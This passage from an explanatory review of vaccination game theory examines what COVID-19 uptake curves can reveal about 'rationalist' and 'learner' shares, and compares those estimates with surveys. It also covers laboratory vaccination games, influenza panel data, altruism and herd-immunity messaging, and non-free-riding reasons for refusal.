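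| Quantity | Can a perfect uptake curve reveal it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum vaccination rate | Yes | It sets how fast the remaining rationalists vaccinate |
| Total share of rationalists | Yes, if the shortage ends | Their uptake dies away at a constant rate |
| Learners' gains, when positive | Yes, but not always which group has which gain | A larger gain makes learners vaccinate faster |
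| Rationalists' gains | No | They act in the same way for a gain of 0.01 or 0.5 |
| Gains of zero or below | No | Nobody vaccinates, whether the gain is −0.1 or −0.9 |
| Sizes of separate refuser groups | No, only their total | None of them adds anything to uptake |

Uptake data therefore can't reveal the size of a rationalist's gain from vaccinating if that gain stays negative. Someone who would accept the vaccine for a small payment and someone who would refuse any offer both appear as unvaccinated. In the American study, the speed at which learners change their behavior also reveals the rationalists' gain, but only because the model assumes that everyone has the same gain.

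A parameter can be identifiable in theory but still hard to estimate from real data. In the American study, the constant that converts the payoff gain into a learner's probability of seeking a dose was identifiable, but its estimates were unreliable, so Aghaeeyan and colleagues fixed it at 1. This changed the share of rationalists among non-refusers by less than 10% in every state. They also tried letting the benefit B rise when a state began to treat vaccinated people differently, but the three extra parameters made the estimates too variable, so they kept B constant.

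In the identifiability paper, Aghaeeyan and colleagues simulated a 40-day campaign for older and younger people, added random errors of about 10%, and fitted the model 1,000 times. The true share of rationalists was 39.1%, and the estimates averaged 38.6%, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. For the older learners, who made up 15% of the population, the standard deviation was about 5 points, a third of the group's size. Aghaeeyan and colleagues judged such estimates reliable. But they fitted the same equations that had generated the data and began each search within 50% of the true values, two advantages that real studies don't have.

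### Other explanations of the same curve

Aghaeeyan and colleagues acknowledge that several groups of rationalists who vaccinate at different speeds could produce a similar curve without any copying, as could several groups of learners. But they reply that other research has found that people differ in how much they rely on social learning. They also think a mixture with intermediate types would be more realistic than their own.

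Researchers who study how new products spread face the same problem. Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2004) note that an S-shaped adoption curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, can come from differences in people's tendency to adopt as well as from social contagion. The curve's shape still carries some information. Young (2007) found in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* that each class of model produces a characteristic pattern of acceleration, or "footprint".

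If each unvaccinated person in a group gets vaccinated at a constant rate, the group's daily uptake is highest on the first day and falls from then on. The blog post *Heterogenity and the S-Shaped Diffusion Curve* shows that adding several such groups together gives a cumulative curve that never accelerates. Acceleration would therefore be evidence of copying, or of some other change over time. This test is little help for the COVID-19 vaccines, because uptake in early 2021 followed deliveries, which could produce acceleration by themselves, and after a shortage uptake may only slow down.

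The town example shows how hard it can be to tell the explanations apart. A second version of the town has 470 people who vaccinate quickly and 430 slow ones in place of the 500 rationalists and 400 learners. The slow ones never copy anyone and vaccinate at a constant rate of 6.5% a week when doses are plentiful. The 100 refusers and the 50 weekly doses stay the same.

| Week | Coverage with rationalists and learners | Coverage with quick and slow people, no copying |
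|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 63% | 63% |
| 20 | 70% | 71% |
| 30 | 81% | 80% |
| 40 | 86% | 85% |

The two curves differ by at most about 1.3 percentage points in the first 40 weeks. Perfect data would still separate them, but in real data the effects of reporting delays, holidays and policy changes could easily be larger than this difference. The estimated share of quick deciders is similar under either explanation, at 50% in one town and 47% in the other, but the claim that the rest were copying others is much less secure.

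Eligibility rules also affect when people get vaccinated. *COVID-19 vaccine coverage among immigrants and refugees in Alberta* describes a phased rollout that reached everyone aged 12 and over only by mid-May 2021. A teenager vaccinated in the first week of eligibility could therefore look like a learner, because the dose came late in the rollout.

Beall, Flores Anato and colleagues (2025), in *A Canadian multi-province study of COVID-19 vaccine coverage*, tracked first and second doses in the four largest provinces. Three large surges in vaccination each came about two weeks after a change in eligibility. Alberta had another in September 2021, after the province announced a vaccine mandate for staff in healthcare facilities and a $100 incentive, and began requiring proof of vaccination for non-essential services. In one week that month, 12% of unvaccinated residents got a first dose in the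 fifth of neighbourhoods with the largest share of recent immigrants, compared with 4% in the fifth with the smallest share.

The fitted model cannot produce such a surge. Its payoff gain for Alberta barely changes, so learners can speed up only as coverage rises, and an increase from 70% to 75% would make them vaccinate just 7% faster. This mismatch may be one reason for Alberta's wide interval. In the United States, the share of rationalists correlated only weakly with the density of vaccination sites (−0.24) and with the proportion of people living more than ten miles from one (−0.37). This is some evidence against distance as the main explanation, but these measures don't cover working hours, appointments or eligibility.

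Assuming that everyone in a state has the same payoff gain can also lead the model to misclassify people. A healthy 25-year-old whose gain became positive only when an employer required the vaccine could be a rationalist who got vaccinated at once, but would look like a learner. In their preprint, Aghaeeyan and colleagues attribute a poor fit in Louisiana to this assumption. The model predicted no new first doses there from about October 2021, although people were still getting them.

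### Comparing the estimates with a survey

Surveys of people's intentions provide a check that does not depend on the equations. For its *COVID-19 Vaccine Monitor* (2021), the US health research organisation KFF interviewed a representative sample of American adults in January 2021 and contacted them again six months later. By then, 92% of those who had planned to get vaccinated "as soon as possible" had received at least one dose, compared with 54% of those who had wanted to "wait and see".

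Some people who delayed vaccination gave reasons that closely match success-based learning. One in five adults had been vaccinated after saying in January that they would wait, would get vaccinated only if required, or would definitely not. About a quarter of this group said they were persuaded by seeing others, especially friends and family, get the vaccine without side effects. Others named their doctors (11%) or pressure from friends and family (8%). A few mentioned that vaccinated people could travel more freely, which is closer to a rationalist's reason.

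The sizes of the groups match less well. In January 2021, 47% of adults KFF surveyed had received a dose or wanted one as soon as possible, equal to the fitted share of rationalists. The match is partly luck, because the surveyed share rose quickly, from 34% in December to 55% in February and 64% in April, when KFF reported that all adults were eligible.

This growth was much faster than the learner equation allows. The fitted payoff gain in California stayed at about 0.093, so when 18% of American adults had a dose in February, the model would have fewer than 2% of learners seeking one. Yet the share of adults who were vaccinated or eager had risen by 21 percentage points since December. Many of these people had probably changed their minds after hearing about the vaccine and then joined a queue. The model would tend to count them as rationalists, because uptake data don't show when people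 decided to get vaccinated if doses were scarce.

The 6% share of refusers also looks low. In July 2021, 14% of adults told KFF that they would definitely not get the vaccine, and another 3% would get it only if required. However, 24% of the people who gave one of these answers in January had a dose by July. If the true share of refusers was 14%, the model would treat the extra 8% as learners who had not vaccinated yet. If the rationalists' share stayed the same, the learners' share would be 39% instead of 47%.

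Other people became less willing to vaccinate. Among the adults who had planned to vaccinate quickly or to wait, one in ten now said that they would refuse or would get vaccinated only if required, and many of them blamed side effects. One man in California had planned to get vaccinated as soon as possible, but lost interest when people told him how sick they had felt afterwards. In the model, learners may meet someone who persuades them to vaccinate, but never someone who puts them off.

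### No feedback from uptake to infection

The main limitation of these estimates is that the fitted model takes cases and deaths from official records, so uptake does not lower infection in the model. Bauch and Bhattacharyya's pertussis model did include an epidemic that responded to coverage.

The fitted COVID-19 model therefore contains no free-riding. At 60% coverage, an unvaccinated resident of the town faces no epidemic and would lose 0.2 by getting an influenza vaccine. In the COVID-19 model, 60% coverage has no effect on the payoff gain, and learners are more likely to vaccinate than at 50%. Vaccination may have reduced real cases, but the weights on cases and deaths are too small for this to matter.

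Some Americans may have skipped the vaccine because others had taken it. The fit would count them as learners who had not vaccinated yet, while in Canada it would count those who never vaccinated as refusers. It would also count anyone who vaccinated promptly as a rationalist, whether they had compared their own costs and benefits, wanted to protect a grandparent, or had an employer who insisted. The finding that 47% of Americans behaved as myopic rationalists therefore describes how quickly they vaccinated and is not evidence that they acted out of self-interest.

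The model also predicts that everyone except the refusers will eventually vaccinate if the gain stays positive, because learners always have someone to copy. In the United States, that would be 94% of people aged 12 and over. For Canada, the prediction is true by definition, because Aghaeeyan and colleagues defined refusers as the people who had not vaccinated by June 2023.

The preprint gives a reason to doubt the American prediction. Aghaeeyan and colleagues used data up to April 2022 and let the benefit change over time. They found that learners in most states had almost stopped getting vaccinated in the last months of the data, and that in 19 states fewer than half of the learners had received a dose. They attributed the slowdown to falling cases and deaths and to the end of restrictions on unvaccinated people. The published study stops in October 2021 and keeps the benefit constant,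 so it misses most of this slowdown.

### What a health campaign can do with the estimates

Aghaeeyan and colleagues recommend a campaign in two phases. The first makes the vaccine easy to get for people who already want it. The second tries to increase the benefit that learners see, and should start sooner where there are more learners. The town example fits this advice. The shortage ends in week 10 with 500 rationalists and in about week 14 with 700, so the second phase would be needed about a month earlier with 500.

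The order of the phases remains sensible even if the slow group does not copy anyone, because eager people vaccinate first under either explanation. The choice of message is less certain, because stories from satisfied vaccinated people should help if slow people are learners but will do little if they are waiting for time off work or a nearby clinic. Aghaeeyan and colleagues suggest that Alberta and Saskatchewan could recruit social media influencers. The KFF interviews point more towards relatives and doctors, since 17% of the initially reluctant people who got vaccinated said a family member had persuaded them, and 10% named a doctor or other health provider.

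The estimates do not identify which people are learners, and they may not apply to another vaccine. Someone who rushed to get a COVID-19 vaccine may skip the influenza vaccine every autumn. The estimates also do not show how much bad news it would take to stop the rationalists, because uptake data do not reveal how much they gain from vaccination. Two states could have the same uptake curve until a scare made them differ, even if most people narrowly prefer the vaccine in one and strongly prefer it in the other.

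Aghaeeyan and colleagues suggest that culture may help explain why 64% of Canadians but only 47% of Americans behaved as rationalists. Part of this gap may reflect the method and the rollout rather than a difference in how people decide, because the two studies defined refusers differently and Canada's eligibility rules and vaccine certificates followed their own timetable.

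## Checking the free-riding prediction against how people choose

The model that Aghaeeyan and colleagues fitted to COVID-19 uptake contains no free-riding, so its close fit cannot show whether people free-ride. Vaccination games make predictions about behaviour that researchers can test more directly. As more people get vaccinated, the rest should become less willing to, and coverage should settle below the level that is best for the group. If people learn from experience, those who skip the vaccine and fall ill should be more likely to take it next time.

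National uptake figures are a poor test of the free-riding prediction because prices, news and the epidemic change at the same time as coverage. Economists and psychologists therefore run laboratory experiments in which they tell people the cost of a vaccine and the risk of infection, and pay them according to the outcome. The players don't have to get to a clinic or weigh rumours, so it is easier to see how they respond to other people's choices.

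### Vaccination games played for money

In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014) had 269 students at Rutgers University play a vaccination game in groups of eight to ten. The game had 24 rounds, each representing an influenza season. Players started with 2,000 points, and every 200 points were worth a dollar at the end. The vaccine cost 20 or 60 points and halved the risk of infection. Infection cost an unvaccinated player between 100 and 400 points. After every round, players learned how many people had vaccinated and how many had fallen ill.

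Players vaccinated less when others had vaccinated more. In high-risk rounds, the estimated probability of vaccinating was 83% if nobody else had vaccinated in the previous round and 57% if everybody else had. In low-risk rounds, it was 42% and 29%. The theory predicts this direction, but the response is weak. A myopic rationalist who expected everyone else to vaccinate again would never have paid for the vaccine, since nobody could then catch the disease, but more than half of the players in high-risk rounds would still have paid.

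Each earlier infection raised a player's probability of vaccinating by about 7 percentage points, although the rounds were independent and the players had seen the exact risks. Someone calculating payoffs would have ignored these infections. Illness among the other players had no significant effect once Ibuka and colleagues controlled for vaccination coverage, so the results support learning from one's own experience more than learning from others'.

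Players' choices changed most at the start. In the first round, 67% of players vaccinated, and this rate dropped by an average of 14% over the next two rounds. The overall rate was 53%.

Lim and Zhang (2020), in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, compared play with the equilibrium more closely. They recruited 384 students in Hong Kong, who played 20 rounds in groups of eight that changed every round. The instructions described a village where people could turn red, and each player could pay 5 units of money for a "shield" that gave complete protection. One randomly chosen round determined each player's pay, which averaged about US$14. The infection risk followed Bauch and Earn's formula for a disease that circulates steadily.

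In the symmetric equilibrium, each person vaccinates with the same probability, so in a group this small the number who vaccinate can fall below the herd immunity threshold by chance.

| R0 | Cost of infection (vaccine costs 5) | Vaccinations needed for herd immunity | Equilibrium vaccination rate | Actual rate | Groups with herd immunity at equilibrium | Groups that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
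| 2 | 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 | 24% | 0 | 9% |
| 2 | 40 | 4 of 8 | 52% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| 4 | 16 | 6 of 8 | 68% | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 80 | 6 of 8 | 89% | 74% | 95% | 67% |

Vaccination rose with the cost of infection and with R0, as the theory predicts. Players also vaccinated less when Lim and Zhang replaced the real risk curve with a straight line, which makes the risk lower at most levels of coverage.

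Uptake levels fit the prediction less well. Players bought the shield a quarter of the time even when it was never worth the price. When infection cost the most, they bought fewer shields than their own self-interest called for. If players chose independently at the rate in the last row, an unprotected player had about a 24% chance of losing 80 units. Refusing the shield therefore saved 5 units but carried an expected loss of nearly 20, so carelessness or a taste for gambling explains these refusals better than calculated free-riding.

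Lim and Zhang conclude that mandates are unnecessary if the benefit of vaccination is large enough compared with its cost. Their last row supports this only weakly, because a third of the groups still fell short. In that condition an average of 5.9 players vaccinated, almost exactly the group optimum of six. The shortfall came mainly from poor coordination, with too many vaccinations in some groups and too few in others. This random variation would be smaller in a large population.

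In *Using Game Theory to Examine Incentives in Influenza Vaccination Behavior* (2012), Gretchen Chapman and colleagues tested whether self-interest kept players from protecting the group. "Young" players contributed more to herd immunity, and "elderly" players had more to lose from influenza. When players earned money for their own points, more elderly than young players vaccinated, as at the Nash equilibrium. When they earned money for the group's points, more young than elderly players vaccinated, and total points were higher. The players evidently understood how to protect the group and did so when they earned money for it.

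Experiments with other games have found motives that the basic model leaves out. Böhm, Betsch and Korn (2016), in *Selfish-rational non-vaccination*, introduced the Interactive Vaccination (I-Vax) game, in which the vaccine can have side effects. Players reacted strategically to the incentives, but those who cared more about other people's payoffs were more likely to vaccinate. Losses from vaccinating also influenced players more than losses from the disease, a pattern known as omission bias. Galizzi, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *Bandwagoning, free‐riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions*, report that some players in the I-Vax experiment always free-rode, some never did, and others switched with the incentives.

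*Heterogeneous vulnerability and vaccination behavior* (2025) found that more vulnerable players vaccinated more often, in line with the Nash equilibrium, but some players vaccinated every time, whatever the others did. These players seem to have been guarding against the worst outcome instead of estimating its probability. *The Effects of Endowment Size, Heterogeneity and History in a Binary-Choice Experiment* (Lockhart, 2014) found that groups in a repeated game modelled on influenza vaccination could reach the social optimum but could not sustain it.

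The games therefore show that some people free-ride when they know the risks and other people's choices, but few people know either outside the laboratory.

### What people do after catching influenza

Walsh, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Using a computational cognitive model*, followed a panel of American adults over five influenza seasons, from 2015–16 to 2019–20. The first survey had 2,173 respondents, and the analysis kept the 1,686 who provided data for at least four seasons. Respondents reported whether they had been vaccinated and whether they thought they had caught influenza, and answered the same questions about up to 15 relatives, friends and colleagues. One of the researchers was Raffaele Vardavas, whose 2007 model introduced the experience score.

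The table shows the share of respondents who vaccinated in the final season, grouped by what happened to them the season before. The last column shows the prediction of the researchers' own model.

| Previous season | Vaccinated in the final season | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated, no influenza | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| Vaccinated, influenza | 88.4% | 66.8% |
| Not vaccinated, influenza | 34.5% | 45.4% |
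| Not vaccinated, no influenza | 16.0% | 20.4% |

Unvaccinated people who fell ill were twice as likely to vaccinate the next year as those who stayed well, which is what an experience-based learner would do. But habit had a much stronger influence than illness, and about two in three of the unvaccinated people who fell ill skipped the vaccine again.

Contacts mattered too, though less. Respondents were more likely to vaccinate if more of their contacts had either vaccinated and stayed well or skipped vaccination and fallen ill. The share of contacts who vaccinated did not strongly predict the decision by itself, so people seemed to respond more to their contacts' outcomes than to how many of them vaccinated.

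Walsh and colleagues compared these influences using a memory model, in which people recall an earlier season, their own or a contact's, and base their choice on it. Recent and frequent experiences are easier to recall. In the fitted model, vaccinating and staying well oneself had slightly more influence than 24 contacts doing the same. A season two years back had 45% of the weight of the latest one, whereas Vardavas and colleagues had assumed 70% in their influenza model.

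Of the three decision rules, learning from one's own experience fits the survey best, with copying people who did better playing a smaller part. Some of the apparent learning may have another cause, since a person with a heart condition who vaccinates every autumn on a doctor's advice looks the same in the data as one who has learned the habit. The memory model also exaggerates the effect of illness. It predicts that a third of vaccinated people who fell ill would drop the vaccine, but only 12% did. Many may have put their illness down to a cold or bad luck, and there were no medical records to check.

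The survey cannot test the collapse in coverage that Vardavas and colleagues predicted after a winter without an epidemic. Influenza caused an average of 29 million cases a year in the United States between 2011 and 2020, so respondents had no such winter to react to.

### Altruism

If people want to avoid infecting others, coverage should be higher than at the Nash equilibrium. In a 2012 study, Eunha Shim and colleagues asked 427 university employees how much they worried about catching influenza and about spreading it. The magazine Yale Scientific reports that self-interest accounted for 75% of the motivation and altruism for 25%. *Nash versus Kant* (De Donder, Llavador and colleagues, 2024) describes the estimate slightly differently, saying that concern for others had a quarter of the weight of concern for oneself. In Shim's model, coverage would be 27% if everyone were selfish, 34% with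 this degree of altruism and 46% at the group optimum. Altruism therefore closes a little more than a third of the gap between selfish and optimal coverage.

De Donder and colleagues studied measles vaccination in six countries. They asked parents how likely and how bad they thought side effects were, and used the answers to calculate the coverage that self-interested parents would produce. Actual coverage was higher in every country. It was closer to a "Kantian" equilibrium, in which no parent would want everyone to raise or lower their probability of vaccinating by the same factor. Such parents ask what would happen if everybody acted as they did, so they take the effects on other families into account even if they don't care about those families.

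The comparison is stronger than fitting a model to coverage alone, because the perceived costs came from a survey. It does not establish that parents reason in a Kantian way, since trust in a doctor or the routine of the infant check-up could also raise coverage above the selfish level. However, many parents in a second survey, in France and the United States, said that herd immunity motivated them to vaccinate.

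Altruism can also encourage free-riding among people who are not altruists. Amann and Alyousuf (2026), in *Who Vaccinates When Others Matter*, a theoretical study in the Ruhr Economic Papers series, divide the population into self-interested people and altruists who count infections among their own contacts as a loss. The share of people who stay unvaccinated is

(√(A² + 4k) − A)/2

where k is the cost of the vaccine relative to the worst-affected person's expected loss if nobody vaccinates, and A is the share of altruists multiplied by the strength of their concern.

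When k is 0.25, the model without altruists gives 50% coverage, below the optimum of 59%. If half the people are altruists and their concern is strong enough (A = 0.2), coverage reaches the optimum. About 80% of the altruists then vaccinate, compared with 39% of the others, who are at lower risk of infection because the altruists' vaccination protects them.

Stronger altruism pushes coverage above the optimum, where extra vaccinations cost more than the infections they prevent. This result depends on leaving out the satisfaction altruists get from helping and, as in their other model, on the absence of a herd immunity threshold. Amann and Alyousuf also find that appeals to altruism make subsidies less effective, because they persuade some of the people who would otherwise have vaccinated for the subsidy. Their model uses no data, so it cannot show how many altruists there are.

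Experiments show that people vaccinate more to protect those who cannot protect themselves. In *The willingness to vaccinate increases when vaccination protects others*, Böhm, Meier and colleagues ran the I-Vax game with 297 players. The odds of vaccinating were 2.4 times as high when the unvaccinated people were unable to get the vaccine as when they were unwilling.

Some people also treat vaccination as a duty. In *Vaccination as a social contract*, Korn, Böhm and colleagues (2020) asked players to share money with others before and after a vaccination game. Vaccinated players became less generous to unvaccinated ones, whether or not they were in the same group, while unvaccinated players made less of a distinction. In a fourth experiment with 1,212 people, the same pattern appeared when the choice was for or against "option A", and also when one player's choice had no effect on the others.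 Part of the reaction may therefore be dislike of people who choose differently rather than punishment for free-riding.

### Telling people about coverage and herd immunity

A health authority that explains herd immunity could encourage people to free-ride, but it could also give them a reason to protect others or show them that vaccination is normal.

Galizzi and colleagues told 1,365 adults in the United Kingdom that a certain percentage of the people around them, from 10% to 95%, were vaccinated against influenza, or gave them no message. Intention to vaccinate rose with the stated coverage up to 75%, then stayed flat or declined slightly, but it was always higher than without a message. They suggest that free-riding begins to offset the wish to conform at high coverage. The flattening is weak evidence for this, because it would also occur if everyone who could be persuaded by the message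 already had been.

Verelst, Kessels and colleagues (2021), in *No Such Thing as a Free-Rider*, found no sign of free-riding. They asked 4,802 people in Belgium, France and the United Kingdom to choose repeatedly between two imaginary vaccines that differed in six ways, including how many people had already taken them. Higher coverage made a vaccine more attractive in every country, both to adults choosing for themselves and to parents choosing for a child. Verelst and colleagues conclude that game-theoretical models seem inappropriate for describing real vaccination decisions.

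However, the design makes free-riding hard to detect. Each description stated separately whether the disease was rare or common, so respondents had little reason to infer a lower risk from high coverage. They did respond to stated risk when the disease was severe, preferring a vaccine against a common disease to one against a rare disease. The experiment shows that people like to do what others do if the risk stays the same, but free-riding depends on the risk falling as coverage rises.

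Böhm, Betsch and colleagues (2026), in *Health Games*, summarise a meta-analysis of 43 studies with 101,720 participants that tested whether telling people about community protection makes them more willing to vaccinate. The average effect was positive but small, about an eighth of a standard deviation (g = 0.12), and larger (g = 0.29) when people experienced community protection through an interactive simulation or virtual reality. On average, then, explaining herd immunity did not make people less willing to vaccinate.

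Some messages do discourage vaccination. People became less willing to vaccinate after learning that coverage among refugees was high, because their own vaccination seemed less necessary. In *Behavioural consequences of vaccination recommendations*, Böhm, Meier and colleagues used a repeated game with 288 players and found that recommending a vaccine only to high-risk groups reduced uptake among everyone else.

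People also respond to a weaker vaccine in the opposite direction from the equilibrium prediction. In eight studies with more than 7,900 participants, people were less willing to vaccinate when the vaccine was less effective. In the town, replacing the perfect vaccine with one that works for 80% of people would raise equilibrium coverage from 55% to about 67%, because each vaccination would protect others less and so give them more reason to get vaccinated. The participants seem to have paid more attention to how good the vaccine was than to how much protection they would have without it.

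### Refusal for other reasons

The main objection to vaccination games is that most people who refuse a vaccine are not free-riding. They distrust the vaccine or the people who recommend it, doubt that it works, or find it hard to get.

Differences between vaccines support this objection. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2018) observe in *Increasing Vaccination* that most infants in most countries get their recommended vaccines, while many adults and even health workers routinely skip the influenza vaccine. If free-riding were the main cause of refusal, refusal should be most common where coverage is high enough to protect the unvaccinated, so people would refuse the measles vaccine most. Part of the difference is that measles is more serious than influenza, but parents also have an appointment at which someone offers the vaccine.

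Access and effectiveness mattered most to the people Verelst and colleagues surveyed. For British adults choosing for themselves, the estimates imply that a free and directly available vaccine was worth about 1.7 times as much as a rise in national coverage from 30% to 90%. In Belgium, an adult who wants an influenza vaccine typically sees a doctor for a prescription, buys the vaccine at a pharmacy and returns to the doctor for the injection. Coverage there has usually been below 25%. Shim likewise told Yale Scientific that many people skip the influenza vaccine because it is inconvenient, and that some parents think vaccines are unsafe for their children.

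Beliefs about safety can shift with small changes in information. In an earlier survey in Flanders, Verelst and colleagues did not say how severe the side effects were, and side effects were the most important factor in people's choices. When they specified that severe side effects were highly unlikely, side effects became one of the least important factors.

Low coverage can have causes other than free-riding, so it is not enough to show that people free-ride. Voinson, Billiard and Alvergne (2015), in *Beyond Rational Decision-Making*, modelled a population with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing opinion. Sceptics give twice as much weight to harm from the vaccine as to harm from the disease, and supporters do the reverse. People can change their opinion and tend to adopt the more common one. In the model, the disease never disappeared under voluntary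 vaccination, and coverage oscillated when the disease was moderately contagious. A vaccination game could also produce both results, so observing them would not show whether free-riding or confirmation bias was the cause.

The two kinds of model are more alike than Voinson and colleagues suggest. In their equations, the rate of vaccination is a logit function of the weighted harm from infection minus the weighted harm from the vaccine. This is the smoothed best response with perceived harms that differ between sceptics and supporters.

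Modellers can give the same reply to the whole objection, that the payoffs in a vaccination game are perceived ones. *Optimal governance and implementation of vaccination programmes to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* lists financial and non-financial costs among them. Distrust makes the vaccine look more dangerous, a distant clinic makes it harder to get, and doubts about the disease make infection look less harmful. All three raise the relative cost c without changing the equations.

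The reply is correct, but it makes the model much harder to refute. The model can match 30% coverage in the town with a relative cost of 0.71, and 50% coverage with a relative cost of 0.37. Coverage above 60% would contradict the basic game, since no positive cost can produce it at equilibrium, but a modeller can explain even that by adding altruism or social pressure. Bauch and colleagues used the same freedom to reconcile their smallpox model with the polls, by raising the perceived probability of an attack.

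A single relative cost also combines barriers to vaccination that call for different policies. Rumours about side effects and a clinic that closes at five, for example, could both produce a relative cost of 0.37.

The claim becomes testable again if researchers measure the costs before they predict coverage, as De Donder and colleagues did with parents' beliefs, or set the costs themselves, as in laboratory games. Another test is to change coverage while the perceived costs stay the same. A free-rider would become more willing to vaccinate if coverage fell and the risk of infection rose, but someone who believed the vaccine was more dangerous than the disease would still refuse it.

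Researchers have put few models to either test. In *Mathematical models of the interplay between individual vaccinating decisions and disease dynamics*, Bhattacharyya and Bauch (2012) called for closer integration of models and data. Nine years later, Verelst and colleagues wrote that most published models of changing health behaviour were still purely theoretical, with no empirical data to set their parameters and no validation.
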